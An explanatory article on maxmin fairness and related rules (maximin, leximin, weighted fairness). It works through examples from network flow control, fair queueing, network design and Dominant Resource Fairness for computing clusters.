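# Maxmin fairness in network design, resource allocation and matching

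## What is a maxmin fair allocation?

Maxmin fairness is a rule for dividing a scarce resource among several parties. It makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Communication engineers adopted the rule around 1980 to share the capacity of data networks. Economists and computer scientists now apply it to matching people with jobs, organs and rides, where they usually call it Rawlsian fairness, after the American philosopher John Rawls. Authors sometimes confuse its name with those of two related rules, maximin and leximin. Maximin maximizes only the smallest share, so it can leave part of the resource unused even when others want it. Leximin gives the same allocation as maxmin fairness when the resource can be divided into arbitrarily small pieces, but the two rules can choose different allocations when goods are indivisible.

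### Sharing one link

Suppose a communication link can carry 10 units of data per second, and three users want to send 2, 4 and 10 units per second. The link cannot meet all three requests, which total 16. An equal split would give each user 3.33 units. The first user needs only 2, so the other two split the unused 1.33, which brings each of them to 4. The maxmin fair shares are therefore 2, 4 and 4, which fill the link and meet the first two requests in full.

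Course slides from the University of Toronto give a formula that covers every case of this kind. Each user receives the smaller of their request and a common cap *f*, which is set so that the shares add up to the capacity. In this example, *f* is 4. Raising the cap from zero until the link is full is the simplest instance of water-filling, the procedure engineers use for whole networks.

An equal split of 3.33 each wastes capacity, because the first user cannot use their full share while the other two still need more. First come, first served wastes none, but the result depends on the order in which users arrive. If they arrive in ascending order of their requests, they get 2, 4 and 4, but if the user who wants 10 arrives first, that user takes the whole link.

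Economists know the same situation as a claims problem: a bankrupt estate, say, that cannot cover its debts. Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, call the capped division "constrained equal awards" and connect it with the principle of equality before the law in the *Mishneh Torah*, the medieval code of Jewish law. They set it against proportional division, which they trace to Aristotle, and against a rule that equalises what each claimant loses. On the link of capacity 10 the rules give very different results:

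| Rule | User who wants 2 | User who wants 4 | User who wants 10 | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin fair (constrained equal awards) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Equal split, remainder not passed on | 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| First come, first served, largest request first | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Proportional to requests | 1.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The cap also makes exaggerating demand pointless here. If the third user asked for 100 units instead of 10, proportional division would give them about 9.4, but they would still get 4 under the cap.

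### Maximin, leximin and maxmin fairness

A *share* (or *utility*) is a number measuring what one party receives, such as a data rate, a payoff or a chance of being matched. The *feasible set* contains all the lists of shares that the resources allow. For the link, it consists of every list of three non-negative numbers that add up to at most 10 and do not exceed the requests. *Total utility* is the sum of the shares, and the *utilitarian rule* maximises it. On the link, many allocations satisfy this rule, including (2, 4, 4) and (0, 0, 10), which both total 10.

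A list is *Pareto efficient* if nobody's share can rise without somebody else's falling. This condition rules out waste, such as the idle capacity under the equal split, but it doesn't depend on how evenly the shares are distributed, so (0, 0, 10) and (2, 4, 4) are both Pareto efficient.

The *maximin* rule only requires the smallest share to be as large as possible. On the link, the smallest share cannot exceed 2 because the first user wants no more than that, so every feasible allocation with no share below 2 is a maximin optimum. These optima include (2, 4, 4), (2, 2, 6) and (2, 2, 2), even though the last leaves four units unused while two users get less than they want.

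The defect matters in practice. Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski (2004), in *Telecommunications Network Design and Max-Min Optimization Problem*, point out that at least one maximin optimum is always Pareto efficient, but large problems usually have many optima and standard software returns one of them more or less at random. In their example, a planner assigns clients to service facilities, and one client lives far from every possible site. That client's distance determines the worst case whatever the planner does, so maximin gives no guidance about the other clients.

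Maximin can be satisfied before a medical budget is fully spent. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) considers a patient whose welfare is very expensive to improve. As an illustration, suppose a budget of 100 is available for three patients. Two gain 1 unit of welfare for each unit spent, while the third gains only 0.1 and can absorb at most 50, so the third patient's welfare cannot exceed 5. Raising all three to 5 costs 60 and satisfies maximin, which then gives no reason to spend the other 40.

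*Leximin* fixes this by maximising the smallest share, then, among the lists that achieve this, the second smallest, and so on. (Chen and Hooker call the same rule "leximax".) *Fairly Wired* (2025) compares two lists by sorting each in ascending order and finding the first position at which they differ; the list with the larger entry there wins. On the link, (2, 4, 4) beats (2, 3, 5) and (2, 2, 6) at the second position. In the medical example, leximin gives the 40 unspent units to the two patients who can still benefit, and the result is 25, 25 and 5.

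A leximin optimum is always Pareto efficient, because a change that raises somebody's share and lowers nobody's also improves the sorted list (*When One Good Is Not Enough*, 2026). But the ordering is extreme in that no gain higher up the list, however large, can make up for a loss at the bottom. For example, Pióro (2010), in *On the notion of max-min fairness and its applications to routing optimization*, ranks (2, 2, 2) above (1, 100, 1000), because its first entry is larger and the later entries are ignored.

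*Maxmin fairness* takes a different route. It does not rank lists against each other but tests a single list against possible complaints. An allocation is maxmin fair if nobody's share can rise unless the share of someone no better off falls. Radunović and Le Boudec (2006), in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications*, state the condition formally, following a standard 1987 textbook on data networks. Let *X* be the feasible set. A list *x* in *X* is maxmin fair on *X* if, for every other list *y* in *X* and every party *s* with yₛ > xₛ, there is a party *t* with

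yₜ < xₜ ≤ xₛ.

Party *s* would like to move from *x* to *y*, and party *t*'s loss blocks the move. On the link, (2, 4, 4) is maxmin fair because the third user can gain only if a user who has 4 or 2 loses. The list (2, 3, 5) is not maxmin fair, because the second user can rise from 3 to 4 by taking only from the user who has 5. The condition xₜ ≤ xₛ has to allow equality. When two parties split 10 units as (5, 5), either can gain only by taking from the other, who has the same amount, so a strict inequality would reject the even split.

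### Uniqueness and existence

A feasible set has at most one maxmin fair allocation. Le Boudec (2021), in *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*, gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose *x* and *y* are both maxmin fair and differ. Then somebody gets more in one list than in the other; say that some parties get more in *y*, and among these let *i* be the one with the smallest share in *x*. Since *x* is maxmin fair, the rise of *i* must hurt some party *j* with yⱼ < xⱼ ≤ xᵢ. But *j* does better in *x* than in *y*, and *y* is maxmin fair too, so moving from *y* to *x* must hurt some party *k* with xₖ < yₖ ≤ yⱼ. Chaining the inequalities gives

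xₖ < yₖ ≤ yⱼ < xⱼ ≤ xᵢ.

So *k* also gets more in *y*, and has a smaller share in *x* than *i* does, which contradicts the choice of *i*.

If a maxmin fair allocation exists, it is the only leximin optimum, a result that Radunović and Le Boudec credit to Sarkar and Tassiulas. The proof compares the fair list with any other feasible list, considering only the parties whose shares differ. The lowest share that any of these parties has in either list cannot occur in the fair list. A party with that share in the fair list would have more in the other list, and that increase would require a party who was no better off in the fair list to fall below the lowest share, which is impossible. The lowest share therefore occurs only in the other list, so that list loses the leximin comparison.

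Conversely, a leximin optimum is a maxmin fair allocation when the feasible set is convex and compact. Convex means that any mixture of two feasible lists is feasible. For example, if (0, 10) and (10, 0) are possible, so is (5, 5). Compact means, for lists of numbers, that the set is bounded and contains its boundary. Every compact set has a leximin optimum. If such an optimum *x* on a convex set were not maxmin fair, some feasible list *y* would give a party *s* more without taking anything from the parties at or below the level of *s* in *x*. A mixture of *x* with a small enough share of *y* would then give *s* slightly more, take nothing from the parties at or below that level, and keep the parties above it still above it. The mixture would beat *x* under leximin, which contradicts the optimality of *x*. Hence a maxmin fair allocation exists on every compact convex set. *The Price of Opportunity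 Fairness in Matroid Allocation Problems* (2024) uses the same geometry to pick out a single leximin point for a matching problem with several groups.

Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for a maxmin fair allocation to exist. Radunović and Le Boudec prove that one still exists when each party's own continuous, increasing utility function is applied to its share, even if the resulting set of utilities is no longer convex.

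### When nothing passes the test

When goods are indivisible, the set of feasible allocations is not convex, and a maxmin fair allocation may not exist. Suppose two parties hold 1 each and there is one indivisible prize worth 1. If one of them must receive it, the feasible allocations are (1, 2) and (2, 1). Both are leximin optimal, since both become (1, 2) when sorted. Neither is maxmin fair, because the party with 1 could have 2, and only the party who now has more would lose. Allowing the prize to be thrown away adds the allocation (1, 1), which is not maxmin fair either, because each party could gain without the other losing anything.

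Radunović and Le Boudec regarded such sets as artificial and knew of no real network that produced one. Pióro describes a network that does, in which two traffic flows run between the same two points over two paths of capacity 1 and 2, and each flow must use a single path. At the allocation (1, 1), either flow can still increase alone, but both cannot increase together. If the flows may split across both paths, the maxmin fair allocation gives each 1.5.

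Even a unique leximin optimum can fail the maxmin test. Ogryczak and colleagues give an example with two possible outcomes, (1, 3) and (2, 1). Leximin selects (1, 3), because the smallest shares tie and 3 beats 2. But (1, 3) fails the test, because the first party could have 2 instead of 1 and the loss would fall on someone with 3. Ogryczak and colleagues, like Pióro, still call any leximin optimum "max-min fair". This is only a difference in wording for divisible flows, but for indivisible goods it hides the fact that there may be no allocation that passes the maxmin test.

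A lottery can restore a maxmin fair point. If a fair coin decides between (1, 2) and (2, 1), each party expects 1.5. When every possible lottery is allowed, the expected shares fill the line segment between the two outcomes, which is compact and convex, and its maxmin fair point is (1.5, 1.5). Other cases need unequal odds. With the outcomes (1, 3) and (2, 1), a lottery must pick (2, 1) with probability 2/3 to give both parties an expected share of about 1.67, although leximin ranks (2, 1) below (1, 3) once the draw is over. Fairness in people's chances (*ex ante*) can therefore conflict with fairness in what they end up with (*ex post*). In both examples, one party still receives only 1 after the draw.

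### Weights

Sometimes the parties do not have equal standing. One user may pay for a better service, or one account may serve a hundred people. *Weighted maxmin fairness* gives each party *i* a positive weight wᵢ and applies the usual test to the ratios xᵢ/wᵢ. One party's share can then be raised only by lowering the share of another whose ratio is no higher. On compact convex sets, a weighted maxmin fair allocation still exists and is unique, because dividing by a weight only rescales each share.

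A large weight does not always mean a large share. Rutgers University's *Max-min Fair Share Algorithm*, a page of course notes, divides a capacity of 16 among four sources that request 4, 2, 10 and 4 and have weights 2.5, 4, 0.5 and 1. The result is 4, 2, 6 and 4. The source with the smallest weight gets the most because the other three request only 10 in total, which leaves 6 for it.

The choice of weights can also change the character of the rule. If the three users in the first example have weights equal to their requests, their maxmin fair shares become 1.25, 2.5 and 6.25. This is proportional division, with each user receiving 62.5 per cent of their request. Whether it serves the worst-off better than (2, 4, 4) depends on whether the worst-off user is the one with the fewest units or the one with the smallest fraction of their request, and that choice can't be made mathematically.

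### What the worst-off can count on

For a given measure of shares, a maxmin fair allocation makes the smallest share as large as any feasible allocation can.

A maxmin fair allocation can be unequal. Ogryczak and colleagues show that maximin produces equal shares whenever an equal allocation is Pareto efficient, but often no such allocation exists. In Le Boudec's example, one flow crosses two links of capacity 10, a second flow uses only the first link, and nine more use only the second. Ten flows must share the second link, so each gets 1. The second flow gets the remaining 9 on the first link, because reducing it to 1 would make the shares equal without giving any other flow more.

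The rule also doesn't guarantee any particular level. The third patient in the medical example stays at 5 because no amount of spending could raise it further. On a single link with capacity *C* and *n* users, everybody gets either their full request or at least *C*/*n*, but this bound falls as *n* grows. If a fourth user who wants 10 units joins the original three, the cap drops from 4 to 2.67, and the user who wanted 4 and used to get it now gets only 2.67.

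## Why did network engineers adopt maxmin fairness, and how do they compute it?

In a data network, a transmission from one point to another usually crosses several links, and on each link it competes with a different set of other transmissions. Engineers call such a transmission a *flow* or *session*, and call the task of setting its sending rate *flow control*.

Without flow control, a network can waste most of its capacity. Le Boudec gives an example in which two sources share a link that carries 110 kilobits per second. The first source's traffic then crosses a link of capacity 100, and the second's crosses a link of capacity 10. The first source sends 100 and the second sends 1,000. The shared link drops traffic in proportion to what each source sends, so 10 gets through from the first source and 100 from the second. The second source's last link then drops 90 of that 100, and the network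 delivers only 20 in total. If the second source sent only 10, the network would deliver 110, and the second source would still get 10 through. The Internet suffered this kind of waste in the mid-1980s, and engineers call its extreme form congestion collapse.

Avoiding waste does not settle who should get what. One candidate is the utilitarian rule, which here means maximising total throughput. Consider again the network in which one flow crosses two links of capacity 10, a second flow uses only the first link, and nine others use only the second. If the long flow gets *x*, the other flows can use 10 − *x* on each link, so the total is

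*x* + 2(10 − *x*) = 20 − *x*.

Total throughput is highest when the long flow gets nothing. A long flow uses capacity on every link along its path but counts only once in the total, so maximizing throughput tends to exclude the users whose traffic crosses the most links.

### How the rule entered networking

*Bottleneck Flow Control* (Jaffe, 1981) studied users who each have a fixed path through a network and want both high throughput and low delay. Jaffe's solution gives equal throughput to all users held back by the same bottleneck. According to Gafni and Bertsekas (1984), it requires that each session's rate, multiplied by a constant reflecting the session's priority, not exceed the idle capacity of any link on its path. If three equal sessions share a link of capacity 10 and the constant is 1, each session gets 2.5, leaving 2.5 idle to keep queues short and make room for fluctuations.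 H. Hayden's 1981 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a simpler rule that lets traffic fill a fixed fraction of each link.

Gafni and Bertsekas had telephone calls in mind. A new method of coding speech split it into packets that carried the core of the sound and packets that carried finer detail. A busy network could drop the detail, so callers would hear poorer sound instead of losing the call. The network could therefore raise or lower a call's rate smoothly, but someone had to decide which callers would get poorer sound.

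Network engineers applied leximin to the sessions' rates and justified this as equal treatment. They customarily held that a fair network should treat sessions the same regardless of the distance between their two ends. Two sessions of the same priority should therefore get the same rate whenever the network can trade one's rate for the other's without overloading a link or slowing a third session. Maximising throughput violates this condition because it penalises a session for each additional link it crosses.

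In 1974 Nimrod Megiddo had already studied "lexicographically optimal" flows from several sources, which are leximin optimal in the amounts that the sources send, as part of the theory of network flows. Engineers applied the idea to controlling live traffic. The textbook *Data Networks* by Dimitri Bertsekas and Robert Gallager (1987) then gave the field its standard definition of maxmin fairness, along with the bottleneck test and the water-filling procedure.

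Gafni and Bertsekas cite twelve works, but none by Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971, and none in welfare economics. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, credit the maxmin criterion to three earlier works on networks and remark that it assumes users have equal rights to the resource. The connection to philosophy was explicit by 2004, when Ogryczak and colleagues presented leximin as a formal version of Rawls's principle of justice. Two years later, Radunović and Le Boudec wrote that fairness criteria in networking rest on findings from social welfare theory. This fairly describes the mathematics, since leximin has a long history in economics, but Gafni and Bertsekas argued from the customs of network engineering.

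### The bottleneck test

Checking the definition of maxmin fairness directly means comparing an allocation with every other feasible one. In a network with fixed paths, a much easier test gives the same answer. A link is a *bottleneck* for a flow if the flow uses the link, the link is full, and no other flow on the link has a higher rate. An allocation is maxmin fair exactly when every flow has a bottleneck link. Le Boudec proves this, and the proof is short when each flow follows a single path.

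Suppose first that every flow has a bottleneck, and consider any change that raises the rate of a flow *s*. The bottleneck link of *s* is already full, so some other flow on it must slow down. That flow was no faster than *s*, by the definition of a bottleneck. Raising one flow's rate therefore always lowers the rate of another flow that was no faster, so the allocation is maxmin fair.

Suppose that some flow *s* has no bottleneck. Every link on its path then either has spare capacity or carries a flow faster than *s*. We raise the rate of *s* by a small amount δ. The links with spare capacity can absorb the increase. On each full link, we pick one faster flow and lower its rate by δ, but if we pick the same flow on two links, we lower it only once. The new rates are feasible if δ is small enough. Only flows faster than *s* have slowed down, so the original allocation was not maxmin fair.

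With this test, anyone who knows the rates on the links along a flow's path can check whether the flow's user has a legitimate complaint. The test also covers users who want only a limited rate. Gafni and Bertsekas give such a user an imaginary private link whose capacity equals the requested rate, and this link is the bottleneck when the request is met in full.

### Water-filling in a network

Water-filling constructs an allocation in which every flow has a bottleneck. All rates start at zero and rise together. When a link fills up, the rates of the flows that use it stop rising, and the others continue until every rate has stopped. The full link that stops a flow is its bottleneck, because the other flows on that link stopped at the same time or earlier and so have no higher rate.

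Radunović and Le Boudec illustrate this with a network of three links and two flows. The first flow uses a link of capacity 7, the second uses a link of capacity 3, and both then share a third link of capacity 8. The two rates rise together to 3, when the second flow's own link is full and its rate stops rising. The first flow's rate keeps rising to 5, when the shared link is full (5 + 3 = 8). The maxmin fair rates are therefore (5, 3). The second flow's bottleneck is its own link, while the first flow's bottleneck is the shared link, so the first flow can't use the 2 units still free on its own link.

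A computer can jump from one stopping point to the next instead of raising the rates gradually. For each link, it divides the remaining capacity by the number of flows still rising, and the smallest quotient is the next stopping point. In the example the quotients are 7, 3 and 8/2 = 4, so the first stop is at 3. Removing the second flow leaves quotients of 7 and 5, so the second stop is at 5. With *n* flows and *m* constraints, the work grows only in proportion to *nm*. If some flows have guaranteed minimum rates, the procedure starts from those rates and raises only the lowest.

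When a flow can use several paths, water-filling on the path rates can miss the maxmin fair allocation. In another example from Radunović and Le Boudec, every link has capacity 1. The first source can reach its destination directly or through a relay, while the second source must go through the relay and shares the relay's outgoing link with the first source's indirect path. If water-filling raises the three path rates together, both paths through the relay stop at 0.5 and the direct path continues to 1, so the first source gets 1.5 in total and the second gets 0.5. If the first source instead sent everything over its direct path, each source would get 1.

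The remedy is to apply water-filling to the sources' total rates. If x₁ and x₂ are these totals, the links allow any non-negative pair with x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Both totals rise to 1 and stop. This calculation doesn't give the rates on individual paths, so a planner must then solve for path rates that produce these totals.

### When water-filling fails

Water-filling depends on what economists call *free disposal*, which means that lowering any one party's share, down to some fixed floor, never makes the allocation infeasible. Data rates usually have this property because a source can always send less, but burdens often lack it because when one party does less, another may have to do more.

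Radunović and Le Boudec show this by changing the purpose of their three-link network. The two sources are now servers that send parts of the same stream to one client, which needs a total of at least 7. The fair goal is to make the largest load as small as possible, then the next largest, which is maxmin fairness with the signs reversed. Water-filling starts by setting the loads equal, which would require at least 3.5 from each server. The second server's link can carry only 3, so the first step has no solution. A fair allocation still exists, with the second server carrying 3 and the first carrying 4.

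A planner could make water-filling work in this small example by entering the second server's limit of 3 in advance. Radunović and Le Boudec reject that as a general method because such limits depend on each network's layout and are not known beforehand. They find the same problem in a network of battery-powered sensors that must deliver certain amounts of data to two collection points. For fairness, the aim is to reduce the highest average transmitting power, but no schedule that delivers the required data uses equal power at both sensors, so water-filling again fails at the first step.

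Their general method, *max-min programming*, replaces the requirement that the rising shares be equal with the weaker requirement that they all reach a common level:

1. Find the highest level *T* such that every share not yet fixed can be at least *T*, while the fixed shares keep their values.
2. Fix at *T* each share that cannot exceed *T* in any solution of step 1.
3. Repeat with the remaining shares until all are fixed.

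If the constraints are linear, each search for *T* is a *linear program*, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints and which standard software can solve quickly. The method needs at most *n* rounds for *n* parties. On the original network, the first round gives *T* = 3 and fixes the second flow, and the second round gives 5 for the first flow. For the server loads, the method finds the lowest ceiling instead of the highest floor. The second server can contribute at most 3 of the required 7, so the lowest ceiling is 4, and this fixes both loads in one round.

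When free disposal holds, water-filling and max-min programming give the same result at every step, but water-filling takes much less computation. Max-min programming also requires that a maxmin fair allocation exist. On one artificial set that has none, Radunović and Le Boudec's procedure stops at (1, 1), which is not Pareto efficient because (1, 3) and (3, 1) are both available.

Step 2 can take most of the computing time. A share that equals *T* in one solution may be higher in another, so the planner can test each such share by solving another linear program that maximizes it. Ogryczak and colleagues describe a shortcut that uses the *dual variables*, numbers that standard software returns along with the solution. Each one measures how much *T* would improve if the planner slightly relaxed the requirement on one share. If it is positive, that share cannot exceed *T*, and the planner can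 fix it without a test. A zero is inconclusive, but at least one dual variable is positive in each round, so every round fixes at least one share.

They tried this on a square network of 16 nodes, with link capacities from 50 to 149 and a flow between each of the 120 pairs of nodes. Flows could split over several paths, and the program chose how much to send along each. It finished in 12 rounds and 0.2 seconds on an ordinary 2004 computer. In the first round, 63 of the 120 flows stopped at 5.286, the lowest rate. The last flow to stop reached 82.145, over fifteen times as much.

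### Reaching fair rates without a central planner

All these methods need somebody who knows every link and flow. Real sessions start and stop constantly, and Gafni and Bertsekas objected that Jaffe's algorithm had to restart whenever this happened. Hayden's algorithm could adjust while the network was running but might temporarily send more than a link could carry.

Gafni and Bertsekas proposed that each session send a control packet along its path from time to time to collect information about congestion, and then correct its own rate. In the simplest version, with *n* equal sessions on one link of capacity *C* and total traffic *F*, a session with rate *r* changes it to

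*r* + [*q*(*C* − *F*) − *r*] / (1 + *qn*).

The term *q*(*C* − *F*) is the session's current target, a multiple *q* of the idle capacity. If the path has several links, the session calculates this value for each link and uses the lowest. The divisor keeps the sessions from overloading the link when they all respond at once.

Suppose *C* is 10, *q* is 1, and one session sends 5 while two new ones start at zero. After one round the rates are 5, 1.25 and 1.25, and after two they are about 4.38, 1.56 and 1.56. The total reaches 7.5 after the first round and stays there, while each further round closes a quarter of the distance to the fair rate of 2.5. Setting *q* to 3 raises the fair rate to 3 and fills 90 per cent of the link, but each round closes only a tenth of the distance. Gafni and Bertsekas prove that, for links of this kind, the more fully the sessions use their bottleneck, the more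 slowly they approach fair rates.

The guarantee holds if the sessions update together or take turns. If one session updates much faster than another, its rate may rise far above its fair level while the other still uses old information, and together they can overload the link. The suggested fix is to prevent a session from increasing its rate twice before all the others on the link have updated once.

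### Fair queueing

These schemes assume that every source follows the rules. Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, asked what happens if some do not. At the time, the switches that forward packets through a network normally served them in order of arrival, so the host computer that sent the most packets got the most capacity. Nagle compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze shared land because each gains by adding animals. Nagle also showed that more memory would not help. Packets expire after a set time, so under sustained overload a switch with unlimited memory and a single queue forwards only packets that are about to expire, and the next switch discards them.

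Nagle proposed changing the incentives. The switch keeps a separate queue for each source host and takes one packet from each non-empty queue in turn, which is called *round-robin* service. A host that floods the switch only lengthens its own queue. It does best by keeping about one packet waiting, which is also good for the network. Nagle therefore supports equal shares because they reward good behaviour, without appealing to the interests of the worst-off.

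Taking turns by packet favours hosts that send long packets. Demers and colleagues corrected this by starting from an ideal switch that sends one *bit* from each queue in turn. Such a switch would give every active user an equal rate and pass on whatever a less active user left unused, which is water-filling on a single link. Real switches must send whole packets, so theirs calculates when each packet *would* finish in the ideal system and sends the packets in that order. Time is measured in rounds, with one bit from each active queue per round. A packet of length *P* has the finishing number

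*F* = max(*F*′, *R*) + *P*,

where *F*′ is the finishing number of the previous packet in the same queue and *R* is the round in which the new packet arrives.

For example, suppose one user has a packet of 1,000 bits waiting and another has four packets of 300 bits, all arriving in round 0. The first user's finishing number is 1,000, and the second user's are 300, 600, 900 and 1,200. The switch sends three short packets, then the long one, then the last short one. After the long packet, the two users have sent 1,000 and 900 bits. If they had taken turns by packet, they would have sent 1,000 and 300 bits after one turn each. Albert Greenberg and Neal Madras proved that what a user has sent never differs from the ideal by more than the longest packet's length.

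Demers and colleagues also had to decide who counts as a user, which the mathematics doesn't specify. Equal shares per source would restrict busy file servers. Equal shares per destination would let a malicious sender use up a receiver's share with unwanted packets, and equal shares per program would reward people for running several programs at once. They counted each pair of source and destination as a user, which they considered the best compromise, although a sender could still claim extra capacity by addressing packets to many destinations.

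In their simulations, fair queueing gave much stronger protection than service in order of arrival. One test added a source that sent data at twice the speed of the outgoing line. With service in order of arrival, this source almost completely shut out a file transfer and an interactive session. With fair queueing, both received their fair shares, and the flooding source received much less than its own because the switch also counted the packets it lost against its share. In another test, a long flow crossed the paths of three short ones. The long flow got less than 60 per cent of its fair share with service in order of arrival and either of two common methods of flow control, but got its full share with fair queueing.

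Fair switches do not necessarily make a fair network, as Nagle admitted. In an example from Le Boudec, eleven sources share a link of 11 megabits per second (Mb/s). After that link, one source has a 10 Mb/s link to itself, and the other ten share a 1 Mb/s link. If every source sends as fast as it can, fair queueing gives each one 1 Mb/s on the first link. The ten then lose 90 per cent of their traffic at the 1 Mb/s link and deliver 0.1 Mb/s each. The lone source delivers 1 Mb/s, although its maxmin fair rate is 10 Mb/s, because packets that will later be dropped fill most of the first link.

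The sources also need feedback. A *window* limits how many unacknowledged packets a source can have in transit. Once the window is full, the source can send new packets only as acknowledgements return, so its rate falls to what the slowest switch on its path allows. At that switch the source gets as much as any other user, so the link is a bottleneck in the sense of the theorem. Ellen Hahne proved in 1986 that round-robin service gives maxmin fair rates across a whole network if sources always have data to send and their windows are large enough. Demers and colleagues report that she also found unfair outcomes when windows were too small, even when they were much larger than the path itself could hold. They expected both results to carry over to their own algorithm but could not prove it.

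Separate queues require more work from every switch, and Demers and colleagues left open whether switches could do this at the speed of optical fibre. According to Le Boudec, the preferred solution on the Internet works with a single queue. Each source steadily adds a fixed amount to its rate and multiplies it by a fraction, such as one half, when it detects congestion. Suppose two sources have rates of 2 and 8 on a link of capacity 10. Halving gives 1 and 4, and when the link is full again they have 3.5 and 6.5. Repeating the cycle brings the rates closer to equality. But this analysis assumes that both sources receive feedback equally quickly. If two sources have the same window, the one sending over a longer distance has a longer round trip and gets a lower rate.

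### Choosing routes and capacities

So far we have treated the paths and link capacities as fixed. An operator designing a network can choose them too, and the best choice depends on which flows the operator wants to help. In *Application of the max-min fairness principle in telecommunication network design*, Pioro, Dzida and colleagues (2005) attribute the interest in such models to the growth of Internet traffic, which had made it uneconomical to build more capacity than anyone would need.

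The freedom to buy capacity can make the fair allocation more equal. Suppose capacity costs 1 per unit on every link, the budget is 12, and one of three flows crosses two links while the other two cross one each. Giving every flow one unit costs 4, so each flow can have 3. That uses the whole budget, so no flow can get more without another getting less, and the allocation is maxmin fair. The long flow uses half the budget. Spending the whole budget on the two short flows would maximize throughput, delivering 12 units in total instead of 9.

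Ogryczak and colleagues describe two further design models that extend maxmin fairness beyond users and their data rates. In the first, an operator with a fixed budget prepares for equipment failures. The parties are the possible states of the network, such as normal operation or the loss of a particular link, and each state's share is the revenue the network would earn in it. The maxmin rule protects the operator against the worst failure, while a separate formula, based on the logarithms of the rates, determines how users fare within each state. In the second, an operator must free some capacity on a busy network as a reserve for failures. A flow's share is the fraction of its previous traffic that it keeps, so the rule makes the largest proportional cut as small as possible.

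If traffic can split freely over several paths and capacity is available in any amount, the feasible sets are convex and the answer can be found by solving a sequence of optimisation problems like those above. Operators often face stricter conditions, such as having to send each flow along a single path chosen from several, or to buy capacity in whole modules. Ogryczak and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Jon Kleinberg, Yuval Rabani and Éva Tardos as showing that choosing single paths makes fair routing NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

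When each flow must use a single path, even the first step of leximin, maximising the smallest share, is hard. Suppose every link has capacity 1. Every flow can have a rate of 1 only if the operator can find paths for all the flows that share no links. Deciding whether such paths exist is the *disjoint paths* problem, which is NP-complete. Checking every combination of paths is impractical, because with only two possible paths for each of the 120 flows in the 16-node network, there are 2¹²⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁶. When traffic can split, linear programming avoids this search by moving gradually from one routing to another through mixtures of the two, but single-path routing does not allow those mixtures.

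The method of fixing shares one round at a time can also fail when traffic must use single paths. In the earlier example, with outcomes (1, 3) and (2, 1), the largest possible minimum is 1, but the first party gets 2 in one outcome and the second gets 3 in the other. Neither party is limited to 1, so there is no share to fix. Pioro and colleagues report that the general sequential approach also fails in the more practical, non-convex versions of their design problems.

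Ogryczak and colleagues get around this by working with sums. They first maximise the smallest share, then the sum of the two smallest, then the sum of the three smallest, and so on. This produces the same ranking as leximin, because once the earlier sums are fixed, a larger sum means a larger next share. In the example both outcomes have a smallest share of 1, but the sums of the two smallest are 4 and 3, so (1, 3) wins. The advantage is that linear constraints can express these sums without naming the parties who are worst off. For shares y₁, …, yₘ, the sum of the *k* smallest is the maximum over all numbers *r* of

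*kr* − Σⱼ max(*r* − yⱼ, 0).

For *m* parties this adds *m*² + *m* variables and *m*² constraints, but no new yes-or-no decisions. When shares can take only a few values, such as grades of service, a planner can instead minimise the number of parties in the lowest grade, then the number in the two lowest, and so on. Both methods identify the leximin optimum when routes cannot split, but choosing a path for every flow remains NP-complete.

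## How are computing clusters and large networks shared this way?

A network flow receives only a data rate, but a job in a computing cluster needs several resources at once, mainly processors and memory, in proportions that differ between jobs. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) introduced the standard rule for sharing such clusters.

Ghodsi and colleagues found that most tasks on a Facebook cluster of 2,000 machines needed about 2 processors and 2 gigabytes (GB) of memory, but some needed mainly processors and others mainly memory. The scheduling software of the time nevertheless divided each machine into *slots* with fixed amounts of both resources and applied maxmin fairness to the number of slots per user. Tasks smaller than their slots leave capacity idle, and larger tasks overload the machine.

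Other ways of reducing a mixed bundle to one number also have flaws. One is to equalise the number of tasks each user runs. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Under this rule, both users run 2.25 tasks and B holds 75 per cent of the processors. A gains nothing from sharing, because it could run 2.25 tasks on half the cluster. B could get even more by reporting every two tasks as one. Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance Through Proportional Fairness*, reject this rule because users with larger tasks get more of each resource.

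Adding up each user's fractions of the resources and equalising the sums can leave a user worse off than with an equal private share of the cluster. Ghodsi and colleagues give an example with 70 processors and 70 GB of memory, in which one user needs 2 processors and 2 GB per task and the other needs 1 processor and 2 GB. The first user gets 43 per cent of both resources and runs 15 tasks, but could have run 17.5 with half the cluster.

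### Dominant Resource Fairness

A user's *dominant share* is the largest fraction they hold of any one resource. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) applies maxmin fairness to these dominant shares. One of A's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. One of B's takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is processors. If A runs *y* tasks and B runs *z*, the rule makes *y* and *z* as large as possible subject to

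*y* + 3*z* ≤ 9 (processors), 4*y* + *z* ≤ 18 (memory), 2*y*/9 = *z*/3 (equal dominant shares).

The solution is *y* = 3 and *z* = 2. A holds 3 processors and 12 GB, B holds 6 processors and 2 GB, and both dominant shares are two thirds. The remaining 4 GB stay idle because neither user can run more without another processor.

| Rule | A's tasks | B's tasks | A's dominant share | B's dominant share |
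|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cluster each | 2.25 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Equal number of tasks | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Equal sum of fractions | 2.52 | 2.16 | 56% | 72% |
| DRF | 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Market with equal budgets | 4.09 | 1.64 | 91% | 55% |

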